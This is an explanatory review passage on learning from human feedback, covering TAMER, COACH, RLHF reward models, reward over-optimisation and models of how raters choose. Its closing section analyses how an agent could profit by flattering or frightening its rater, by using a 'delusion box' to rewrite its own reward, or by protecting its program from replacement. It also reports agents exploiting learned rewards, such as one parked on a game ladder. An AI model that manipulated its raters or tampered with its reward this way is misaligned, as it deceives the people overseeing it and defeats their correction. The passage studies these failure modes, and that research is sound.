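Reward fits the data worst, since almost everyone praised steps that had no worth in themselves. The other three explanations each fit some of the data. Praise fell as the dog improved, as an advantage would, but it did not fall to zero. The people who rewarded every path tile behaved as if they were rating places rather than moves. Ho and colleagues favour the view that praise is a message. They report that their results as a whole, including a third set of experiments with programs that actually learned from the feedback, show a strong bias towards communication.

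These were short lessons with cartoon dogs, so the exact amounts may not apply to other tasks. But in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) report related evidence from people being punished, who expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates the same thing.

### TAMER: acting on predicted feedback

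If feedback is not reward, an algorithm need not add it up over time. TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, avoids doing so:

1. The agent takes an action, and the person gives feedback a moment later.
2. The program assigns the feedback to the action it probably refers to, and trains a model to predict the feedback for any action in any state.
3. In each new state, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. It ignores any feedback that might come afterwards.

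This amounts to setting γ to 0. The dog on the path compares +1 for a step forward with −0.5 for a step back, so it goes forward on every tile and reaches the house. It has no reason to loop because it never counts the praise it could earn by stepping back first. Crediting each action only with its own feedback is called myopic training, which some researchers have also proposed as a safeguard against manipulation of the rater.

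TAMER assumes that the person has already taken the consequences of each action into account. If she reports the true reward instead, the agent chooses badly. When its battery is low, the soda-can robot expects a reward of 1 for waiting and 0 for recharging, so it waits and its battery stays low.

With the owner's numbers, the dog enters the house if the discount factor γ is below about 0.82. With the textbook's rewards, the robot prefers recharging to waiting if γ is above 0.4. A γ of 0.6 would therefore work for both, but the range of suitable values depends on the task and on what the teacher's numbers mean, which the designer does not know. A longer delay before the payoff also requires a higher γ, since at 0.6 a reward ten steps away counts for less than 1% of its size.

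TAMER has other weaknesses. It cannot learn a direction from a teacher who praises every step on the path equally, because it then predicts the same praise for going forward and going back. It misreads praise for an action that the agent has not taken yet. Yu and colleagues report that it also does badly when a rating scale has no negative numbers, which is why they subtracted the midpoint from their participants' ratings. This is probably because the model initially predicts 0 for untried actions, so a bad action rated one out of ten looks better than any untried one. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi write that shortsighted agents of this kind have succeeded in several applications but tend to overfit.

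### COACH: feedback in place of advantage

TAMER predicts one amount of feedback for each action in each state. But people praise the same step less as the learner improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) concluded that the advantage function is a good model of human feedback and introduced an algorithm based on this idea, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans).

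An ordinary actor-critic algorithm has two parts. The actor holds the policy. The critic estimates the value of each state and uses the estimates to judge every transition:

reward + γ × value of the new state − value of the old state

If the robot waits on a low battery, this comes to 1 + 0.9 × 18.62 − 18.62 = −0.86, which is the advantage of waiting under the policy of recharging. If the value estimates are correct, the result equals the advantage on average. The actor then makes actions with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

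COACH leaves out the critic and puts the person's feedback f in its place:

change in the policy's parameters ∝ f × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to adjust the parameters to make that choice more likely. Praise moves the parameters in this direction, and criticism moves them the opposite way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes a version for deep neural networks in which f can only be −1, 0 or 1, so the teacher can't indicate how strong the praise or criticism is.

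The program also has to guess which action the teacher was reacting to. The original COACH assumed a delay of six steps, or 0.2 seconds, while the later version assumed one step, which lasted just over a second. The survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) reports that COACH performed well when a person taught a small wheeled robot several behaviours, including navigation and following.

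The method also has theoretical support. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that E-COACH, a variant that also applies later feedback to earlier actions, converges if the feedback equals the advantage under the agent's current policy. The key step is that the advantages in any state average to zero when weighted by how often the policy takes each action, so later feedback adds nothing, on average, to the credit for an earlier action.

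Ho's teachers did not quite do this, as they were still giving 0.43 for correct steps after a week of perfect performance, when the advantage of those steps was 0. Such feedback does not average to zero, so if an algorithm passes it back to earlier actions, a step back may earn credit for the praised step forward that follows it, and the loop can return. Basic COACH has a different problem if the owner gives +1 for a step in either direction, because the two adjustments cancel on average and the dog gets no consistent push towards the house.

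A designer also can't simply save old feedback and reuse it. Praise for the robot's first trip to the charger measured an improvement on its policy at the time, which was to search until the battery ran flat. Once the robot has changed its habits, the same praise overstates the trip's advantage. COACH therefore needs a teacher who keeps watching and adjusts her standard as the robot's behavior changes.

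Yu and colleagues tested whether marks out of ten correlated less well than good-or-bad labels with the quantities that TAMER and COACH are designed to estimate. They found no significant difference for either algorithm. Their data do not show which algorithm interprets human feedback more accurately.

### When value passes for reward

Adding up feedback is harmless if the feedback measures the advantage over the best possible policy. The best action then always scores 0 and every other action scores less, so no loop of actions can have a positive total score. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) cites a proof of this by Knox and colleagues, who also found that agents did poorly in a set of tasks when the learned reward only approximated the advantage. The paper itself studies what happens when the feedback measures value instead.

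Marklund and colleagues begin with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, the assistant would please her by finding a healthier ice cream. They call something wanted for its own sake a terminal goal, and something wanted as a means to an end an instrumental goal. An assistant that gives high reward to vegetables because Alice expects good things to follow from them has conflated reward with value.

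The smallest example in which this goes badly wrong has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay":

- The common state has reward 0. If the agent tries to move, it reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε. Otherwise it remains where it is.
- The instrumental goal has reward −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal goal.
- The terminal goal has a large reward M. The agent always goes from there to the common state.

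Performance here means the average reward per step over an unlimited time, without discounting. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step at each goal. It earns 19 per 102 steps on average, or 0.186 per step, which is the best possible. An agent that never leaves the common state earns 0. The worst policy is to go to the instrumental goal and stay there, earning −1 per step. Marklund and colleagues call this severe misalignment.

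The value of a state, written V\*, is the expected total by which future rewards exceed the best long-run average when the agent starts in that state and acts optimally. If the common state is set at 0, the instrumental goal has a value of 18.63 and the terminal goal 19.81. The instrumental goal has the worst reward but almost the highest value, because the terminal goal's reward is one step away.

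Let r be the true reward and r̂ (r-hat) the reward the agent actually maximises. Marklund and colleagues say that r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β if there are a positive number c and a constant k such that

c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V\*

with β above 0 and at most 1. The numbers c and k only change the scale and the zero point, which have no effect on the ranking of policies by average reward. At β = 1, the agent treats value as if it were reward. The table shows the results for M = 20 and ε = 0.01, with c = 1 and the common state at 0.

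| Degree of conflation β | Average r̂ from always moving | Average r̂ from staying at the instrumental goal | True average reward of the policy the agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.186 | −1 | 0.186 |
| 0.05 | 0.196 | −0.02 | 0.186 |
| 0.10 | 0.205 | 0.96 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.377 | 18.63 | −1 |

Below β ≈ 0.061 the mistake does no harm, and above it the agent adopts the worst policy available. The paper's diagram also uses M = 20 but gives the agent a 1 in 15 chance of leaving the common state. The agent can then visit the terminal goal more often, and the threshold rises to about 0.126. If ε instead stays at 0.01 and M grows, the threshold falls towards 0.01.

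Theorem 1 states that in this example, however small the minimum degree of conflation, every policy that maximises r̂ earns a true average of −1 if M is large enough and ε small enough. Marklund and colleagues' proof, in an extended version of the paper, requires ε to be below β/3 and M above 9/β². With β = 0.1, M would have to exceed 900, but the table shows that 20 can be enough.

### How choices turn value into reward

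The theorem matters only if learned rewards contain some value. In 2024, Marklund and Van Roy proposed a model of human choice that explains how this could happen. In the model, a person compares two short stretches of behaviour and scores each by the rewards along the way plus V\* of its final state. The bigger the difference in score, the more likely she is to choose the higher-scoring one. Someone choosing between two cars does much the same if she considers how well each will age.

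The usual method of learning reward from comparisons assumes that a person's choice depends only on the rewards inside each stretch. Suppose that she compares single transitions that start in the same state. The reward for that state cancels out, and she chooses by the values of the two destinations. The learning algorithm attributes her choices to the destinations' rewards instead. By Theorem 2, if the data are unlimited and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1).

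Theorem 3 puts the learned reward into the three-state example. If the person's judgements of value are correct, the agent ends up at −1 per step whenever

M > (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²)

For ε = 0.01, this means an M above about 1.01. The trip to the terminal goal is worth making only if M is above 1, so the result covers nearly every case in which the person would want the agent to go there. The agent learns the worst policy even though she correctly understands which actions lead to which outcomes.

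The assumption of unlimited data does not matter much here. With M = 20, the model implies that a person would prefer the common state to the instrumental goal only about once in 120 million comparisons, so no real dataset could measure the gap of 18.63 between them. But the agent does not need an accurate estimate of that gap. If it has learned from other comparisons that the terminal goal is 1.19 better than the instrumental goal, as the model implies, it will stay at the instrumental goal even if it rates that goal just 0.012 above the common state.

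When people compare longer stretches of behaviour, more of the rewards fall within them, and the algorithm learns a mixture of reward and value instead of value alone. Marklund and colleagues still expect severe misalignment, since even a small share of value can be enough to cause it. They think future systems might separate means from ends when interpreting choices, but doubt they could do so perfectly.

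### Outside the three-state example

Marklund and colleagues prove Theorem 1 only for their example and leave a more general theorem to future work. They also consider their definition of conflation too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact weighted average of reward and value. They do expect two conditions to carry over. The environment has states with high reward that the agent cannot visit often, and states with high value and below-average reward that it can visit as often as it likes.

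The soda-can robot doesn't clearly meet these conditions. It can visit the charger at any time, but it can also spend most of its time collecting cans. If someone praised it for reaching the charger, it might well recharge too often, but whether it stopped collecting cans altogether would depend on the numbers.

A better match is the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play it with a reward model learned from human feedback. The agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. It could stay on the top rung indefinitely, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game and all further reward. Marklund and colleagues point out that the learned reward was high as the agent climbed, which suggests that it included credit for what came after the ladder. In another game, Private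 Eye, the agent paced below a window instead of catching the suspect behind it, but they attribute part of this behaviour to a different fault, a reward for almost catching him.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients who compulsively wash their hands. In exposure therapy, a patient may start by resisting the urge for a minute and build up to longer periods. A reward model that learns from comparisons between professional transcripts may reward each short success. Because a cured patient has no more sessions, the therapist would get more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise and never moving on. A company would presumably notice and correct this, but the researchers worry that the therapist would then pursue another intermediate goal that needed its own correction.

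Both cases have the same structure as the dog on the garden path, but a loop can have other causes. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) trained a simulated agent to reach a green square. A simulated caregiver rewarded it only for arriving, so praise for intermediate steps could not mislead it. When the reward model had only a twelfth of the usual data and then replaced the caregiver, the agent learned to go in circles. Its internal reward rose while it reached the square less often. To show that people's praise caused a loop, a researcher would therefore have to examine the feedback itself, as Ho and colleagues did with their virtual dogs.

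## Do comparisons remove the need for numbers?

An office worker who doesn't know whether to score the robot's trip to the charger as a 0 or a 5 may still find it easy to watch two recordings of the robot and say which she prefers. Many developers therefore ask raters for choices instead of scores. The learning algorithm still needs numbers, so a reward model estimates the reward for each step from those choices. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

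### From choices to rewards

The usual formula comes from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry on ranking things by comparing them in pairs. A rater sees two clips, A and B. The reward model predicts a reward for every step and adds up the rewards in each clip. The predicted chance that she prefers A is then

P(A preferred) = exp(sum for A) / [exp(sum for A) + exp(sum for B)]

This is a logistic function of the difference between the two sums. If the robot collects three cans in clip A and two in clip B, the difference is 1 and the formula predicts she will choose A 73% of the time. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal sums give 50%.

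Fitting a reward model means running this in reverse. The program starts with arbitrary rewards, predicts every recorded choice, and adjusts the rewards to reduce the loss:

loss = − Σ log (predicted probability of the choice the rater made)

A prediction of 73% for A adds 0.31 to the loss if the rater chose A, and 1.31 if she chose B. If she makes a hundred such comparisons and chooses A 73 times, the loss is lowest when the difference in reward between A and B is about 1. If she chooses A every time, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so the data alone set no upper limit on it.

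The choices also don't determine the general level of reward. If both clips are 25 steps long, adding 5 to the reward for every step raises both sums by 125 and doesn't change any prediction. Like the teacher's bonus for encouragement, such a constant is harmless only if the task never ends.

### The founding experiment

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that this method could train the deep neural networks of the time. Their system ran three processes side by side:

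1. The agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to maximise the predicted reward.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour and sends them to a person, who chooses one, calls them equal or says that she can't compare them.
3. The reward model is a neural network, and the program refits it to all the choices collected so far.

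The program trained several reward models and sent contractors pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and contractors typically took three to five seconds to compare a pair.

The researchers tested the system on tasks that already had a score, which they hid from the agent and used only to evaluate it. On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained on 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as one trained on the true score. Each human result on these tasks comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. The seven Atari games needed 5,500 comparisons, and the results were mixed. The agent never learned to beat the first level of Qbert from human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than the same algorithm trained on the true score, because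 people rewarded it for getting closer to overtaking a car as well as for overtaking one.

The system also learned tasks that nobody had written a score for. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do backflips repeatedly and land upright.

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people gave them more consistently than scores. They also tested whether comparisons are easier to learn from, using a program that gave the reward model either the exact total reward of each clip or only which clip in each pair had the higher total. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the totals varied so widely that they were hard to predict. In the Atari games, neither was consistently better. Human scoring errors cannot explain the advantage on the robotics tasks, because the program's scores were exact.

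In another test, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. The agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up the same volley endlessly. Again, a program had supplied the choices from the true score, so no rater made a mistake. The reward model was trained only on early, clumsy play and had learned only part of what the score rewards.

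### What the choices leave open

Even unlimited comparisons may fit more than one reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly how much of the reward function each kind of data leaves undetermined.

Comparisons between single steps show the order of the rewards but not their sizes, even if the rater never makes a mistake. Suppose a rater of the soda-can robot always ranks finding a can above a step in which nothing happens, and ranks a rescue below both. The textbook's reward of −3 for a rescue fits her choices, but so does the lenient rater's −1, which would make the robot go out searching on a low battery.

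A rater who sometimes makes mistakes can be more informative than one who never does. If her choices follow the logistic formula, she prefers an uneventful step to a rescue 95% of the time when a rescue is worth −3, but only 73% of the time when it is worth −1. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people choose between stretches of behaviour of every length in exactly this way, unlimited data determine the reward for every transition that can occur. These comparisons include a single step against no step at all, so the data also determine the general level of reward. If people compare only complete histories, the data don't fully determine the reward. For example, the robot could get a bonus for reaching the charger and lose it, adjusted for the discount, when it leaves. The optimal policy would stay the same.

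These proofs depend on the exact pattern of raters' mistakes, as Skalse and colleagues stress. Under the formula, a rater makes more mistakes when two clips are close in reward. Real raters also make mistakes because they look away or press the wrong button. If someone presses the wrong button one time in twenty, no matter how bad a rescue is, the plain formula gives every large difference in reward a value of about 3. Christiano's group allowed for this by assuming that 10% of answers were random. But the right percentage presumably varies between people and over a working day, and any error in it distorts the estimated sizes of the rewards.

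Rewards for transitions that could not occur in the training environment remain completely undetermined. This matters if the agent later moves to an environment where those transitions can occur.

### Why a good fit can still produce a bad agent

Developers usually judge a reward model by how well it predicts choices outside its training data. A model can do well on this test and still mislead an agent, because the test averages over typical behaviour while the agent looks for whatever scores highest.

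Suppose the robot's recordings contain a thousand kinds of step, all equally common. The reward model is exact for 999 of them and overrates the last by 10 points, perhaps because the robot is hiding a can behind a door. The average error across the recordings is 0.01. But a robot that can repeat the overrated step will learn to do little else, and the average error across the steps it takes will then be close to 10.

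*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a 2023 proof by Zhu and colleagues that a policy can fail when trained on a reward fitted without allowing for uncertainty. A pessimistic version, which lowers reward estimates where the data leave them uncertain, succeeds if the data cover enough of the relevant behaviour. Collecting comparisons throughout training helps for a similar reason. Once the robot starts hiding cans, the rater sees clips of it doing so and can correct the mistake if she notices what is behind the door.

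### How far to trust a reward model

Training often improves an agent at first and then makes it worse, while the reward model's score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this effect, which they call over-optimisation. Collecting enough human judgements to measure it would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model chose between pairs of answers written by a language model, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these choices. They then optimised against a small model and measured how the gold score changed.

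In the simplest form of optimisation, called best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. A larger n moves the chosen answers further from what the language model would ordinarily write. Gao and colleagues measured this with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For n = 1,000 it is about 6, and for n = 60,000 about 10. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed

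gain = d × (α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α / 2β. At twice that distance it is back to zero, so the selected answers are no better than ordinary ones. For reinforcement learning the researchers found a similar curve with log d in place of the second d, which falls more slowly.

Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the curve, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but over-optimised by about the same amount. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, but in these experiments it had about the same effect as stopping the optimisation early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

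Random error in the reward model does not explain the decline. If the reward model's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting higher scores would still raise the gold score on average, though by less than expected. The gold score fell, so optimisation must have made some of the errors worse.

Some newer methods train the language model directly on the choices, without a separate reward model. They over-optimise too, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which judged answers by how often GPT-4 preferred them to human-written ones. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well. The study also corrected for length, since small models in particular tend to learn that longer answers are preferred, but this did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

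More data should allow more optimisation, and Aouad and colleagues estimate how much. They picture the task as choosing among answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution, with M comparisons to guide the choice and a limit K on the KL divergence. The gain over the original model is then roughly proportional to

√ min(log M, K)

The smaller of the two quantities limits the achievable gain. With few comparisons, raising K brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation, so K should grow only as fast as the logarithm of M. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and raises the achievable gain by about 41%, while doubling the gain from the same starting point would take a trillion comparisons.

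In their experiments, reward models with up to 4 billion parameters learned from up to 300,000 choices made by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, including results from noisy choices. Like Gao's measurements, these results show how well a reward model recovers the judgements it learned from. Neither study tests whether human judgements match what people want, or what happens when an answer wins because its faults are hard to see.

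### What people compare

The logistic formula takes a quantity for each clip as input, and most researchers have used summed reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that people pay attention to something else. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit, and the second shows the car escaping a likely crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened in it, but most people would surely prefer the second.

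Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far a stretch of behaviour falls short of the best decisions available. The regret of a step is the value of its starting state under the best possible policy, minus the return from taking that step and acting perfectly afterwards. This is the advantage under the best policy with its sign reversed. A perfect decision has a regret of 0 and every other decision has more. The probability of choosing A becomes

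P(A preferred) = logistic (regret of B − regret of A)

In the soda-can robot example, the predicted preference reverses depending on whether people judge clips by summed reward or by regret. On a low battery, waiting earns a reward of 1 and recharging earns 0, so people who judge by summed reward should prefer the clip of waiting 73% of the time. But recharging is the best action and waiting has an advantage of −0.86, so people who judge by regret should prefer the clip of recharging 70% of the time.

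A second case is a task in which every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. A clip of two steps towards the goal and a clip of two steps away from it both total −2, so summed reward predicts an even split between them. The first clip has no regret, but the second has a regret of 4, because the agent wastes two steps and needs two more to undo them. Regret predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

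Knox and colleagues prove that if people choose by regret, unlimited comparisons of all possible pairs of clips determine a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. This holds even if the rater never makes a mistake, because her choices still show which decisions have no regret. If people instead choose by summed reward, the guarantee does not hold when raters make no mistakes, when histories can differ in length, or when each clip is a single transition.

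They also collected choices from people who had learned the rules of a delivery game played on a grid. Regret predicted these choices better than summed reward did, and the reward functions learned with it led to better policies. The result fits the evidence that people praise a step for what it leads to. But the regret model assumes that raters can recognise a good decision, which is harder outside simple games. It also takes more computation, because every change to the estimated reward changes which policy is best.

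If people choose by regret but the algorithm assumes they choose by summed reward, it learns the advantage under the best policy and treats it as reward. Exact advantages can safely be summed, but comparisons of clips of equal length determine them only up to a constant. In the goal task, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. If three-quarters of the recorded steps lead away, the average is −1.5. A program that shifts the average to zero, as is common with learned rewards, adds 1.5 to every step. A step towards the goal then has a reward of 1.5 and a step away −0.5, so the agent can walk back and forth forever and gain 1 for every pair of steps. Christiano's group also shifted rewards in this way, but they had removed variable episode lengths from their tasks, which makes an added constant harmless.

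### Which preferences are rational?

Regret compares a decision with what a perfect agent could achieve, but the agent in training may never be perfect. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) consider a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a flawless driver. If a rater prefers it for that reason but the trained car still makes mistakes, the car may follow her preference and drive off the cliff.

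They replace the perfect policy in the regret model with the policy that the rater believes the agent will follow. In a simplified version of the cliff, the safe action gives a reward of 0, and the risky one leads to a second decision, where the correct choice gives 10 and the wrong one gives −10. A rater who expects perfect play should prefer the risky action. But if she expects the trained agent to choose correctly only 40% of the time, the risky action has an average reward of −2, and she should prefer the safe one.

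Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal beliefs as those that produce the best agent after training. They also bound the cost of getting them wrong. If a rater's estimate of the return from one action in one state differs from the ideal by δ, the trained agent's expected return falls short by at most

δ / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an error of 0.1 can lower the return by up to 10. The proof assumes that raters choose between single steps without error and that the agent obeys every choice. In simulations, raters with beliefs close to the ideal usually produced the best agents, and assuming perfect play was often a mistake. In a study with human raters, people made different choices depending on what they were told about an agent's abilities.

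On this definition, a rational rater has to predict how well the agent will perform after learning from her. Dandekar and colleagues acknowledge that this may require knowledge no real person has. She doesn't have to state a number when she is asked to choose, but choosing well may still require a forecast that is at least as difficult as stating one.

### Teaching raters to fit the formula

Developers can also leave the formula as it is and try to change how people choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of doing this with the delivery game. All participants first learned the game's true rewards, so the experiments were about how people turn known rewards into choices. The table shows whether participants' choices moved closer to the intended formula than those of a control group.

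| What the researchers changed | People per group | Towards summed reward | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the sum or regret of each clip | 39 to 43 | Significant shift | Significant shift |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Significant shift | Significant shift |
| Taught it in one game and tested it in another | 10 | Significant shift | No shift |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Small, significant shift | No significant shift |

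The display needs the true reward function, so it can't be used when that function is still unknown. Rewording the question is the easiest option. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Teaching people to calculate regret did not carry over to a new game, perhaps because the lesson tired them out. But even without that lesson, people's choices matched regret more closely than specially trained people's choices matched summed reward.

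In most of the experiments, the reward functions learned from the influenced choices led to good behaviour more often. However, when people were taught to calculate summed reward, they followed the formula more closely but the algorithm learned worse rewards from their choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to what summed reward leaves undetermined. Getting people to follow a formula therefore helps only if the reward can be recovered from choices that follow it.

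The groups were small and the game was simple, but the results show that the wording of an instruction can change the reward an agent learns. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite earlier findings that raters who believe their answers will train a system sometimes override their own judgement to teach it a norm. The virtual-dog trainers seem to have used praise in much the same way.

### One judgement for a whole answer

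Language models generate text one small piece at a time, so an answer of a few paragraphs consists of hundreds of actions. Raters who scored each piece would have to decide how much reward a comma or the word "however" deserves. In the standard setup, which Gao and colleagues used, raters instead compare complete answers to the same prompt, and the reward model gives each answer a single score.

The training algorithm then spreads the credit. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, so its logarithm is a sum with one term for each word. In the simplest version, the update is

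change in parameters ∝ (score − average score) × Σ ∇ log π(word | prompt and earlier words)

If an answer scores above average, training makes every word in it more likely in that context, including the words of a false sentence in an otherwise good answer. Over many comparisons, answers with the false sentence should lose more often than those without it, if raters notice the error, and the sentence then gets a smaller share of the credit. This takes more data than marking the sentence itself would, but nobody has to give the sentence a number. Many systems also train a critic to estimate which words raised or lowered the expected score.

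Comparing whole answers also avoids much of the dispute over summed reward and regret. Both answers start from the same prompt, so the value of the starting point is the same for both. Adding a word has a predictable result, and nothing follows the last word, so the value of the end point is zero. Knox and colleagues note that in this case their regret formula gives the same predictions as summed reward. An unknown constant in the reward also causes no problem, because every answer receives one score and the model cannot choose its prompts.

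These simplifications depend on treating the answer as the end of the task. In a longer conversation, a rater may prefer a clarifying question because she expects it to lead to a better answer. If the algorithm records her choice as reward for the question, it again treats value as reward, and the model may learn to keep asking questions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be especially useful for training language models on longer sequences of decisions, where a rater's choice can also depend on what she expects to happen next.

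## What follows if the person giving the reward is part of the agent's world?

Better questions and formulas help a rater report what she thinks of the agent's behaviour, but they do not stop the agent from changing what she thinks. The objection from position assumes that the agent chooses actions to increase its reward signal, that a person supplies this signal, and that the agent's actions can change that person or what she sees.

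A robot that shares an office with its rater can hardly avoid affecting her, so critics mostly dispute the claim that the agent chooses its actions to obtain reward. Even if it does, it will prefer influencing the rater only if that brings more reward than doing the task honestly.

### When influence pays

Suppose that honest work earns the robot an average of 0.6 per step, out of a possible 1. The robot could instead spend five steps winning over the office worker, perhaps by following her around with compliments. It earns nothing during that time, but afterwards she gives it 1 on every step, whatever it does. The returns are

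honest work = 0.6 / (1 − γ)

influence = γ⁵ / (1 − γ)

| Discount factor γ | Return from honest work | Return from influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60 | 95.1 |
| 0.95 | 12 | 15.5 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 5.9 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 1.6 |

Influence yields a higher reward signal whenever γ is above about 0.903. If the robot stops collecting cans, its true reward is zero, so with γ = 0.99 the policy with the higher reward signal has no value to the office.

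For an agent with γ = 0.99, even up to 50 steps of preparation without reward would still be worthwhile. The incentive disappears if the agent already receives more than about 0.95 per step for honest work, because the improvement no longer makes up for the five lost steps. The incentive to influence the rater is therefore strongest when the task is hard or the rater is strict.

The attempt might also fail. If the office worker then goes back to marking honestly, the robot has lost only five steps of reward, worth about 2.9. With γ = 0.99, trying is worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 8%. If she instead switches the robot off for good after a failed attempt, the chance has to be above 63%.

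A low discount factor protects the person giving the reward only from influence that takes time to work. If a compliment raises the reward she gives on the same step, the agent gains from giving it at any value of γ, including 0.

### The delusion box

In the worked example, influence takes five steps. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers an agent that can change its reward without taking extra steps. A "delusion box" sits between the agent and the rest of its environment, and everything the agent observes, including its reward, passes through it. At first the box changes nothing, but with each action the agent can also send it a program that rewrites the observations before they reach the agent.

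An agent that maximises reward can program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. It may not be sure that the box exists, so Ring and Orseau work out how confident it needs to be. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box, and r the average reward per step it expects without using it. They compare a pessimistic estimate of using the box with an optimistic estimate of leaving it alone:

- Using the box earns at least P × 1, even if the agent gets nothing when there is no box.
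- Leaving it alone earns at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, even if the agent gets the maximum reward when there is no box.

The agent will certainly use the box once the pessimistic estimate is higher, which happens when

P > 1 / (2 − r)

If honest work earns 0.6, the agent uses the box by the time it is 71% sure the box exists. It may well start earlier, since both estimates favour leaving the box alone.

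The problem also arises without a numerical reward. Ring and Orseau consider an agent with a goal defined in terms of its observations and an agent that tries to predict its observations correctly. Both use the box. The first programs it to show observations that meet its goal, and the second programs it to show an easily predictable sequence. But an agent that seeks knowledge of its environment has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself.

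Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's own program. An agent that already gets the maximum reward from the box can gain only by getting it for longer, and it can lose all of it if someone replaces its program. In a simple case, they find that the best policy for reward is also the best for keeping that program intact.

These are idealised agents that no computer could run, and Ring and Orseau argue only informally for most of their claims. A person is also harder to manipulate than the box. The robot cannot install a program in the office worker, so it has to influence her through what she sees, hears, fears or enjoys, and she may notice. But the robot's reward passes through her much as it passes through the box.

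### A corrupted reward channel

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave the standard model a corruption function like the one that Kumar and colleagues later used. In state s, the agent receives

observed reward = C(s, true reward)

If the office worker marks honestly in the kitchen, the function C leaves the true reward unchanged there. If the robot can frighten her in the basement, C might turn every true reward there into a 1. The same function can represent a broken sensor, a software bug or a deceived supervisor. The agent has to do well by the true rewards without knowing either those rewards or C.

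Without some limit on C, no agent can do this reliably. Everitt and colleagues prove the claim by pairing any world whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1 with an opposite world, where a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and a different corruption function cancels the change before the agent sees it. The agent observes the same thing in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. If its true rewards total 70 over 100 steps in one world, they total 30 in the other.

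If the reward signal can be corrupted without limit, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as the greatest possible regret. Regret is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best policy for the same world. Everitt and colleagues call this a no-free-lunch theorem and do not find it surprising, since such a signal may have no connection to the true reward.

More surprisingly, some reasonable limits help very little. Suppose the office has ten rooms, and the robot can go to any of them and stay there. Each room shows a different reward, from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, and the robot knows that at most two of these rewards are false. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent settles in the room that shows 1.0. But the true reward there might be 0.1, and the room that shows 0.1 might be worth 1.0. The agent would then lose 0.9 on every step forever without detecting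 the error.

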